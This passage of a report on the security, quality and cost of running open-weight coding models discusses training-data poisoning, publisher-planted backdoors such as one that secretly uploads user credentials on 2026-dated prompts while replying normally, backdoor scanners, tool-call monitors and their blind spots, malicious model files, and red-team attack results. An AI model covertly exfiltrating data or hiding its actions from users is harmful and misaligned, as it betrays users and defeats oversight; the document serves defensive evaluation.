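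Closed models carry the same risk, because their developers also train on web text and customers can't inspect the training data. A few open developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish their training data. Outsiders can search it for a known attack, but nobody can read all of it.

### A backdoor added by the publisher

Someone who publishes a modified model has much more control over its behaviour than a stranger who posts web pages. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on about 9,000 software-engineering conversations, each in two versions. In one version, the system message gave a year before 2026 and the model did what the user asked. In the other, the year was 2026 and the model also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address, while giving the user the same reply.

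After this training, the models made the upload on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of other requests. At standard settings, no reply mentioned the upload. The larger model's average score on 18 benchmarks was about the same as before the training. A company that tested such a model in December 2025 could have found no problem and then lost its credentials in January 2026.

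Pallakonda and colleagues then trained 161 versions with different amounts of data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more, which a publisher could easily generate. As in the study by Souly and colleagues, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. The researchers built these backdoors themselves and tested only two small models from one family, with one trigger and one harmful action.

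### How well can anyone find a backdoor?

More safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one.

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers in downloaded weights. It first prompts the model to reproduce memorised text, because backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. It then tries fragments of that text as triggers and ranks them by how much of the model's attention each one takes up and how predictable it makes the output. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

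According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have a 25% chance of flagging none. The scanner was less reliable with backdoors that make a model write insecure code, which a software company would worry about most. It reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six such models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

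Other methods may give an investigator a subject to look into but no proof of a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a public model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The search's highest-ranked prompts were about deployment, but none of them activated the backdoor.

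Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways to detect their own backdoor.

| Method | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and factuality benchmarks | The suspect model and a clean one trained the same way | Could not tell them apart |
| Comparing weights with the original model's | The original weights and a clean model trained the same way | The backdoored model had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far |
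| Sampling answers with the randomness turned up | The weights and a way to recognise the harmful call | The harmful call appeared on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts at the highest setting, and never with a clean model |
| Checking each tool call before it runs | Only the tool calls and the conversation | Caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |

Checking tool calls is the most practical of these for an operator. A small classifier flags calls that look dangerous, and a general-purpose model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. This adds about half a second per call on average. A false-alarm rate of 1.73% would still mean three or four false alarms in a task with 200 tool calls. The harmful calls were all the same upload, so the perfect score doesn't show that the monitor would catch a different theft.

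Blocking outbound connections from the agent's workspace would have stopped this upload even if the monitor had missed it. Neither measure helps much against a backdoor that puts a flaw into the code the agent was asked to write, so catching the flaw depends on code review.

### What CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1

A model may also write worse code under certain conditions without anyone having planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible case. The US security company gave DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, 50 programming tasks. For each task, it varied the model's standing instructions using 121 combinations of phrases about who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation in Taiwan. These phrases were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each prompt five times and had another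 language model grade the 30,250 responses. The grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 responses that a person also graded.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without the added phrases, and 27.2% of the time when told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to almost 50%. Each combination had 250 responses, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but doesn't explain how it accounted for testing 121 combinations. The Tibet example may also be one of the more extreme results, so the evidence that some effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

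In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have given it negative associations with certain words, which affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation or the later models that a company would consider now. A company can check for such an effect by running the same coding tasks with and without the names of its customers, projects and regions in the prompt.

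### Altered copies and files that run code

The developer's own account on a sharing site such as Hugging Face is the safest place to get a model, but users can mistake another account for it. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered a model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing, then uploaded it under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI, the original developer. In 2025 researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that attackers could register account names that developers had given up. Software that fetched a model by its old name would then download the attacker's version.

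An organisation can protect against a swapped model file by recording the cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the version it tested and setting its server to reject any file with a different hash. As with remote attestation, which also relies on hashes, a match doesn't show that the original was harmless.

Many people run quantised copies made by third parties. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever produces such a copy can add a backdoor, and that the copy may reach more users than the original. An organisation can avoid this risk by quantising the official weights itself. It should still test the quantised version, because researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that a publisher can design weights that behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation. The same caution applies to adapters, small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves.

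**Files that run code.** Microsoft also warns that attackers can hide malware in model files, so that loading the model runs it. PyTorch, a common AI library, long stored models with pickle, a Python format whose files can contain commands. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged two models whose pickle files opened a connection to an outside computer. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the model's numbers and a description of them, so it is the better choice wherever a developer offers it.

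Some models also come with Python code that they need to run. The loading software usually runs this code only if the operator changes a setting, and someone should read the code first. It is also sensible to load a model for the first time on an isolated machine that holds no secrets.

### The inference server

Even if a model's weights are harmless, the software that runs them may be vulnerable. In April 2025 the developers of vLLM, a widely used inference server, disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-32444) with the maximum severity score of 10. It affected installations that used Mooncake, an optional component for moving data between machines, and let an attacker who could reach certain network ports run commands on the server. In November they disclosed another flaw (CVE-2025-62164) that let a specially made request crash the server and possibly run code on it. New versions fixed both flaws, but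 operators must transfer such updates by hand to a server with no internet connection.

A server without known flaws may still be open to strangers if someone configures it badly. Ollama's API has no built-in login. A standard installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the official version for Docker (software that runs programs in containers) accepts them from other machines, and many tutorials include steps to make the standard installation do the same.

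Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the public internet for Ollama servers every day for a year, except for three days. They found 152,137 addresses where a server accepted requests from anyone. On the last day, in February 2026, 16,059 were active, 53% more than on the first day. A stranger who finds such a server can use its processors, delete its models or install others. An attacker could therefore replace a company's model with a backdoored one under the same name.

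Few of these servers seem to get patched. For five known flaws, Xu and colleagues found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later ran a fixed one. The real repair rate may be higher, because a server's address can change when its owner updates it, and 26.4% of the addresses appeared on only one day. The scan also couldn't reach servers inside company networks, so it doesn't show how well companies with secret code maintain theirs. A company can avoid the mistakes found in the scan by requiring a login, letting only named machines connect, and making one person responsible for updates.

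### Later fine-tuning, fixes and withdrawal

A company that fine-tunes a model must also trust the training data it adds. If it uses records of its agents' past work, these may include bug reports and code from outsiders. Given what Souly and colleagues found, the company shouldn't assume that a large amount of clean data will cancel the effect of a few hundred bad examples. It can record where each example came from and leave out anything outsiders wrote.

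Customers of a frontier API can usually ask for a dated version of a model, whose weights stay the same until the provider retires it, but the results can still change. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that three faults in its serving systems had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who had tested the model in July could not have detected this from its name. Anthropic fixed the faults without customers having to do anything.

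An operator that runs its own copy of a model avoids a provider's faults but has to repair the copy itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If somebody finds a new jailbreak for it, every copy remains vulnerable until its operator acts. Tse and colleagues write that when many products are built on a few base models, one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all those products.

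A new version of a model is a bigger change than an ordinary software patch. It may write different code, refuse different requests and react differently to hostile text, so the company has to repeat its tests before switching. A company that keeps putting this off will end up running a model whose weaknesses are publicly known. Scheduling regular reviews of new versions helps, as does keeping the old version in case the new one performs worse. The company should also keep its own copy of the weights and the licence, since the developer may take down the download page.

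### Does the developer's country matter?

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told IT Brew that these models "tend to perform better" but that she didn't know whether Tanium should offer them to its customers.

CAISI has measured political censorship in several Chinese models. In its 2025 evaluation, it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

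These tests asked political questions, which coding agents rarely have to answer. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told IT Brew that political beliefs probably wouldn't affect technical work such as choosing which tool to call. CrowdStrike's experiment is a reason to test that assumption. However, neither CrowdStrike nor CAISI reported a deliberate backdoor in any of these models.

Running a Chinese model privately removes one common objection to Chinese AI services, that they send data to China. European restrictions have mostly concerned DeepSeek's app and online services. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025 because of how DeepSeek handled personal data, and the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state administration that July.

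Some US rules depend on who developed the model, so they apply even when it runs offline. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, from its systems. It also restricts contractors' use of such AI in defence work, and it can apply to other developers with links to China. Several states, including Texas and New York, have banned DeepSeek from government devices. Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, but that list restricts exports to a company and does not in itself forbid downloading its models. A firm that supplies any government should check its contracts and the current rules before it installs a Chinese model.

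American alternatives include gpt-oss from OpenAI, Gemma from Google and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Tanium found that Inkling was as good as closed models on some tasks. In France, Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models.

A model's name doesn't always reveal its origin. DeepSeek made one smaller version of R1 by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found the same biases in that version, often stronger, although Llama is an American model. An organisation with a rule about origin should therefore ask which model a product started from and which model's answers its developer used for training.

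### Licences and the EU AI Act

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI chose the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss. Other developers attach more conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires a commercial product to display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Under its Llama 4 terms, Meta does not grant companies based in the European Union rights to the multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Both models it released in that series are multimodal, so a French bank could download the weights but would have no right to run them.

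A modified copy is usually subject to the original model's licence conditions, so the operator has to read both licences. These licences generally exclude any warranty. A company that loses money because of a flaw in a free model will probably have no claim against the developer, whereas a paid API contract may offer limited compensation.

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most duties for general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data, on the company that brings the model to market. A firm that only runs a model for its own programmers has few duties, because the Act does not normally class coding assistance as high-risk. It does class monitoring and evaluating employees' performance as high-risk, so a firm that used an AI system to score its developers from their logs could face much heavier obligations.

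A firm that modifies a model can become the provider of a new model under the Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The threshold is higher for the most powerful models.

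Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 32 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own code. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

The limit is about 1,700 times as high, so ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to reach it. A firm that did reach it would have to document its own modification, but not the original developer's work.

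## How much worse is the code, and does that make it less safe?

A downloaded model with no hidden flaws may still write worse code than the frontier model it replaces. Worse code isn't always dangerous, because a test may catch a crashing function before it harms anyone. But a model that often makes mistakes may also leave out a permission check that no test covers.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

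Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago closed models were about as good as the best open-weight model is now. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it measured how long it had been since the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

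Other measures give lags of roughly three to eight months. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI warns against applying this result to other abilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that lag for GLM-5.3 in October, but it used different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened. The newest figures, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on December 3. A company that has to avoid Chinese models such as Kimi may therefore face a longer lag.

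Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) translates the lag into lengths of tasks. It uses data from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, and this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If Claude Opus 4.6 can handle 12-hour tasks, an open-weight model with that lag can handle tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, concludes that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours. That is generous, because a model still fails half the time on tasks at its limit.

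Users notice a difference too. Arena, a website where people compare two models' work without knowing which is which, rates models on front-end code (the part of a website that users see). IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 1824 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1683 in mid-November. On the usual Elo scale, a 141-point difference means people would prefer Fable's work about 69% of the time. Voters judge what they can see on the page, where security flaws are rarely visible.

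### Public tests may understate the gap

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on two software benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 489 real problems from public code repositories, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The table gives the percentage of test cases each model passed, with the standard error.

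| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

GLM-5.2 scores 12 percentage points below Opus 4.8 on the public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and 19 points below it on the private one, PortBench. But scores near 100% leave less room for a gap, so it helps to compare odds, the number of tests a model passes for each one it fails. GLM-5.2 passes 3.0 tests per failure on SWE-bench Verified and 0.7 on PortBench, while Opus passes 6.8 and 1.5. Opus's relative advantage is therefore nearly the same on both benchmarks, with odds about 2.2 times as high.

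The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence that public tests overstate GLM-5.2's coding ability. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified but 5 times as high on PortBench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI found a similar pattern in DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which was roughly level with frontier US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report but behind on others, including PortBench. CAISI put the lag at eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that faulty hosting by third parties may make open-weight models look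 worse than they are. A company that configures its own server badly would also get worse results than the model can produce.

### One developer switches from Claude to GLM

Benchmarks usually stop when a model has finished one task, but *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer's work on a live product at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. From May 11 to June 7, 2026, the developer used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and later Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API. From June 8 to July 5, they used Opencode, an open-source harness, with GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware. The GLM models were quantised to about four bits per parameter.

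The researchers classed commits (saved sets of changes) as repairs if the commit message contained words such as "fix" or "bug". Repairs made up 113 of 246 commits (45.9%) with Claude and 275 of 367 (74.9%) with GLM. The developer added a similar amount of code in both periods, about 76,000 lines with Claude and 80,000 with GLM.

With Claude, the developer made 113 repairs and 133 other commits, so the odds of a commit being a repair were 113 ÷ 133, or 0.85. With GLM, the odds were 275 ÷ 92, or 2.99, which gives an odds ratio of 3.52 (2.99 ÷ 0.85). Large changes made up 35.0% of commits in the Claude period and 23.4% in the GLM period, so the researchers also compared changes of similar size.

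| Size of change | Repairs with Claude | Repairs with GLM | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 15.1% | 46.5% | 4.88 |
| Medium | 61.2% | 80.6% | 2.63 |
| Small | 63.4% | 86.9% | 3.81 |

Combining the three groups gives an odds ratio of 3.61, but the share of commits that were repairs rose only by a factor of 1.6. Odds ratios exaggerate the increase in likelihood when an outcome is common. Peng and colleagues call the three groups levels of difficulty, but they sorted commits by the number of files, lines and packages changed, and a one-line change can be hard.

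Most of the additional repairs were to the program's logic, where the count rose from 61 to 196. Repairs of misused libraries and interfaces rose from 3 to 29, and repairs of syntax and type errors rose from 2 to 20. Only repairs to tests and the systems that run them fell, from 47 to 30, and many of the 47 were maintenance unrelated to Claude's code. Without this category, repairs made up 33% of commits with Claude and 73% with GLM.

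The model may not have caused the whole difference. Anthropic develops Claude Code and Claude together, while Opencode has to work with many models. The GLM period also came later in the project, and the repair share had already risen from 42% to 50% between the first and second halves of the Claude period, as the work moved from building features to stabilising them. Because the study counts repairs by when the developer made them, some repairs in the GLM period may have fixed code that Claude wrote.

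The developer was also the study's first author, chose the order of the periods, knew what the study was testing, and wrote or approved the commit messages that determined the result. Quantisation may also have contributed, but the researchers had no unquantised GLM to compare it with.

A gradual change in the project doesn't easily explain the weekly figures, though, because even the worst week with Claude had a lower share of repairs (55.4%) than the best week with GLM (63.8%). The switch as a whole probably increased the repair work, but one developer's experience can't show how much of that came from the model or what another team should expect.

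The increase in repairs looks large compared with the gap on SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark on which GLM-5.2 scored 62.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. This may be because small errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and doesn't correct its mistakes will complete a 50-step task without error 61% of the time. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, that falls to 36%.

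### What the switch cost

Peng and colleagues estimated the cost of each 28-day period. They allowed 15 minutes of the developer's time per repair, at $35 an hour, a typical cost for a senior engineer in Taiwan.

| Cost | Claude API | GLM on shared hardware | GLM on reserved hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, support staff and premises | Included | $893 | $893 |
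| Developer's time on repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

Running GLM on shared hardware cost 40% less than using Claude, while reserving the hardware for one developer cost 44% more. Both local estimates assume four graphics processors at a combined $16 an hour. The shared estimate bills the developer for 160 hours, a normal working month, and the reserved estimate bills for all 672 hours in the period. The 160 hours is a billing convention, not measured use, since the agents sometimes ran unattended around the clock. Sharing is no longer cheaper than Claude if the developer's share exceeds about 405 hours.

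The API would have cost far more, about $77,000, without prompt caching, in which a provider reuses its earlier processing of text that a harness sends again. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for reused text, which made up 99.3% of the input in this case. Large customers may also negotiate discounts, and a discount of about 45% on the API bill would have eliminated the saving from running the model locally.

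Whether GLM is cheaper also depends on developers' wages. On shared hardware, it saved $5,332 in computing and operating costs but needed 40.5 more hours of repair work, so it is cheaper only if a developer's time costs less than about $132 an hour. At $100 an hour, it would be cheaper if each repair took 15 minutes, but not if each took 25.

Advertised prices for hosted models are a poor guide to the cost of running a model privately. AISI compared Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks that both could solve reliably. At the developers' advertised prices, a task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. But a company that runs GLM-5.2 itself pays for the hardware even when it is idle.

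An organisation with only some secret code might use both models. In a simulation by Peng and colleagues, sending large changes to Claude and the rest to GLM cost 26% less in total than using only Claude, but raised the repair share from 49% to 65%. In practice, even large changes to the most secret code would have to go to GLM.

### Does the code contain more security flaws?

Peng and colleagues didn't count security flaws separately, and most bugs aren't security flaws. But one of their examples shows how an ordinary mistake can expose data. GLM wrote code that called a service inside the company's network but didn't turn off the environment's proxy settings, so the program sent internal traffic through an external proxy. Somebody noticed because the mistake broke the connection, but a similar mistake that didn't break anything could have kept leaking data.

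In 2025 the security company Veracode tested generated code for vulnerabilities directly, giving more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution. The models chose an insecure one 45% of the time. Newer and larger models were more likely to write code that worked, but no more likely to choose the secure solution. In an update that October, GPT-5 with reasoning passed about 70% of the security checks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen3-Coder each passed about half. The average pass rate was still about 55% in Veracode's spring 2026 update. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, so it benefits when customers worry about them.

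Academic tests show the same pattern. BaxBench, published in 2025 by researchers from ETH Zurich and elsewhere, had open and closed models write server programs, then attacked the ones that worked. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. SusVibes, led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gave agents 200 feature requests from real projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% of the solutions worked, but only 10.5% both worked and were secure.

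Suppose a closed model writes working programs for 60 of 100 tasks and an open-weight model for 40, and half of each model's working programs contain a vulnerability. The closed model has produced 30 secure programs and 30 vulnerable ones that look finished, compared with 20 of each from the open-weight model. A company would rate the closed model higher if it counted completed tasks, but would see no difference if it measured the share of working programs with vulnerabilities.

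The results from 2025 therefore suggest that closed models were better at programming but did not consistently write more secure code. The difference between GPT-5 with reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much larger than the difference between Claude and Qwen. These tests don't include GLM-5.3 or the GPT-6 models, so the newest closed models may have gained an advantage since.

Strong closed models may be more useful as reviewers, because a model that is good at building exploits should be better at judging whether a bug is dangerous. On the exploit-building tasks of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI later measured 32% for the open-weight Kimi K3. A model that is good at building exploits may still write vulnerable code when the prompt doesn't mention security.

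### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes write code that depends on a software package nobody has published. Normally the installation fails and the developer notices. But an attacker who learns which package names models invent can register one and publish malware under it. The next agent that invents that name then installs the malware without an error message, so the choice looks correct.

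At the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues presented the best-known measurement of how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back all ten times. An attacker can therefore find names worth registering by asking a model the same question several times.

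The gap between open and commercial models in that study was large, but the models are now old and many of the open ones were small. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found that models with higher scores on a coding benchmark tended to invent fewer packages, which suggests ability matters more than whether the weights are public. A large open-weight model from 2026 should invent packages at a rate well below 21.7%, but neither study tested one.

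Newer systems still invent packages, though Trend Micro, a security company, reported in 2025 that agents which reason and check their work invented fewer than models answering directly. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered "react-codeshift", a package name that a model had apparently made up and that had spread to more than 200 repositories through written instructions for agents. In the Pegatron study, GLM's 29 repairs of misused libraries and interfaces included invented import paths. Some of these paths referred to the company's own code, where an outsider has nothing to register, so the 29 repairs don't measure how often GLM exposed the company to this attack.

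Limiting agents to an internal server of vetted packages defends against hijacking and also prevents most of these attacks, because a package with an invented name won't install even if an attacker has registered that name elsewhere. Someone still has to check new packages before adding them, because an agent may request an invented one and give a convincing reason for it.

### Quantised and smaller models

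Many firms can't run the models in these comparisons at full precision. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at the usual 16 bits each. That is roughly the entire memory of eight high-end graphics processors, leaving no room to process requests. The version Pegatron used takes up about 465 gigabytes and fits on four of them.

Rounding a model's parameters to save memory introduces small errors. In 2025, Giagnorio and colleagues found no significant loss in code generation when models of up to 34 billion parameters were rounded to four bits, but losses could be greater at two or three bits. Nvidia, whose processors run four-bit models especially fast, also reports almost no loss on standard benchmarks at four bits. It is less certain that this holds for an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

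CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at eight bits, apparently the precision that Z.ai uses for its own customers. It reproduced Z.ai's results on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, which is good evidence that the server worked properly. But an operator that runs the model at four bits can't assume that CAISI's coding and refusal results apply to its version.

Quantisation can also affect how safely a model behaves. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues compressed three models and tested them for problems such as toxic answers, privacy leaks and weakness against hostile prompts. The four-bit versions behaved much like the originals, but the three-bit versions were often clearly worse. These were older chat models, but the result is a reason to be wary of extreme compression, even when the model still writes acceptable code.

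Switching to a smaller model means a bigger loss. *Privacy vs Power*, from Galois, a US company that researches secure software, describes an intern's project there in summer 2025. The intern tried to use a model to turn written descriptions of a system into a simulator. Much of the information was classified or controlled, and the intern couldn't even get an estimated date for access to a government-approved model service, so the project used local models with up to 70 billion parameters.

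These models often spent as much effort correcting the format of their tool requests as solving the problem. The intern fixed the formatting with structured output, which restricts a model's output to a required format, but the answers could still be wrong. Galois concluded that supervising the models took at least as long as writing the code by hand.

Small models have improved since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 4.5 bits per parameter, needs about 18 gigabytes, which fits on such a card with a little room for the prompt. But a firm that relies on a model this small may be up to a year behind the frontier instead of four months, and the gap may be wider on private tests. The model may also refuse fewer harmful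 instructions, since smaller open-weight models obeyed more of them in Nakao and Takemoto's hospital study.

### Can review and testing make up the difference?

In both periods, Pegatron had the safeguards a company might rely on to catch a weaker model's mistakes before they reach customers. These included type checking, automated tests, human approval of each change, two AI reviewers and nightly security scans.

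These checks probably caught many of GLM's mistakes, but somebody had to repair them. The longest run of repair commits rose from 18 with Claude to 58 with GLM. The study has no data on faults that reached customers, so it can't show whether the checks caught enough.

The number of flaws that get through depends on both the model and the checks:

flaws that reach customers = flaws written × share that the checks miss

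Suppose a frontier model writes 10 security flaws in a month and a local model writes 20. If checks miss 20% of flaws, 2 of the frontier model's and 4 of the local model's get through. For only 2 of the local model's flaws to get through, the checks would have to miss just 10%. But the checks might get worse, because reviewers would have more faulty code to read. If the checks missed 30%, 6 of the local model's flaws would get through.

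A scanner can detect a password in the code or a database query built unsafely from a user's input, but it usually misses a flaw that lets customers see each other's invoices, because the rule against this is in the company's plans rather than in the code. Logic errors made up 71% of GLM's repairs, and a scanner is least likely to catch security flaws of this kind.

Type checking may help more with ordinary mistakes. TypeScript checks types before a program runs. In the Pegatron study, 63% of GLM's TypeScript commits were repairs, compared with 87% of its Python commits. For Claude, the figures were 42% and 48%. A team that works in a strictly typed language may therefore lose less by switching to a local model.

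After the switch, the department that buys AI services may see a lower bill while developers spend more time on repairs and customers are affected by any flaws that everyone missed. A company could use the savings to pay for more review. By Pegatron's figures, GLM on shared hardware saved $3,915 over 28 days, enough for about 112 more hours of review at $35 an hour. If that rate were $100, the higher cost of repairs would shrink the saving to about $1,280, enough for only about 13 hours.

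## How should an organisation test the options and choose?

A company can't tell from Pegatron's figures how much extra review its own team would need, and published safety tests have similar limits. An organisation can use these tests to rule out a poor model, but it can seldom use them to decide which of two acceptable set-ups suits it better.

### What published comparisons can settle

In its tests of refusals and hijacking, CAISI compared US models that had their providers' safeguards with GLM-5.2 without added safeguards. That comparison is fair for an operator who adds none, but it doesn't cover one who puts a guard model in front of GLM-5.2 and cuts the agent off from the internet.

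CAISI measured coding and cyber ability with the US providers' safeguards switched off, using versions that ordinary customers can't buy. A security team may therefore get less from Opus 4.8 than its score suggests, because the provider's filter will block some of the team's requests.

Scores also depend on the harness and the prompt. CAISI ran every model in one simple harness with a spending limit, and notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. On its mathematics tests, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered scores by 5% to 10%. A company that uses Claude Code or Opencode will probably get different scores.

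Many of the tests are small, and some are private, so outsiders can't check whether the questions were good. Results also go out of date quickly. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, and by October Barry had ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 received only some of the usual tests because of how it was hosted, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

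Developers of open-weight models fill few of these gaps. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to such models and reviewed 37 model families released since the start of 2025. One family met all four, and most met none.

Testing standards are also new. In early 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes agents because their reliability, harnesses and isolated workspaces raise further problems.

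There also seems to be no published trial that randomly assigns developers to a local or hosted set-up. The Pegatron study comes closest, but it followed only one developer.

### Rankings from companies with something to sell

*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh, compared three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8. The testers first used public benchmarks for refusals, jailbreaks, planted instructions, protection of secrets and factual accuracy. Then an AI agent generated about 12 new attacks for each model in each of these five categories.

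| Model | Score on public benchmarks | Score under new attacks | Confirmed successes among new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
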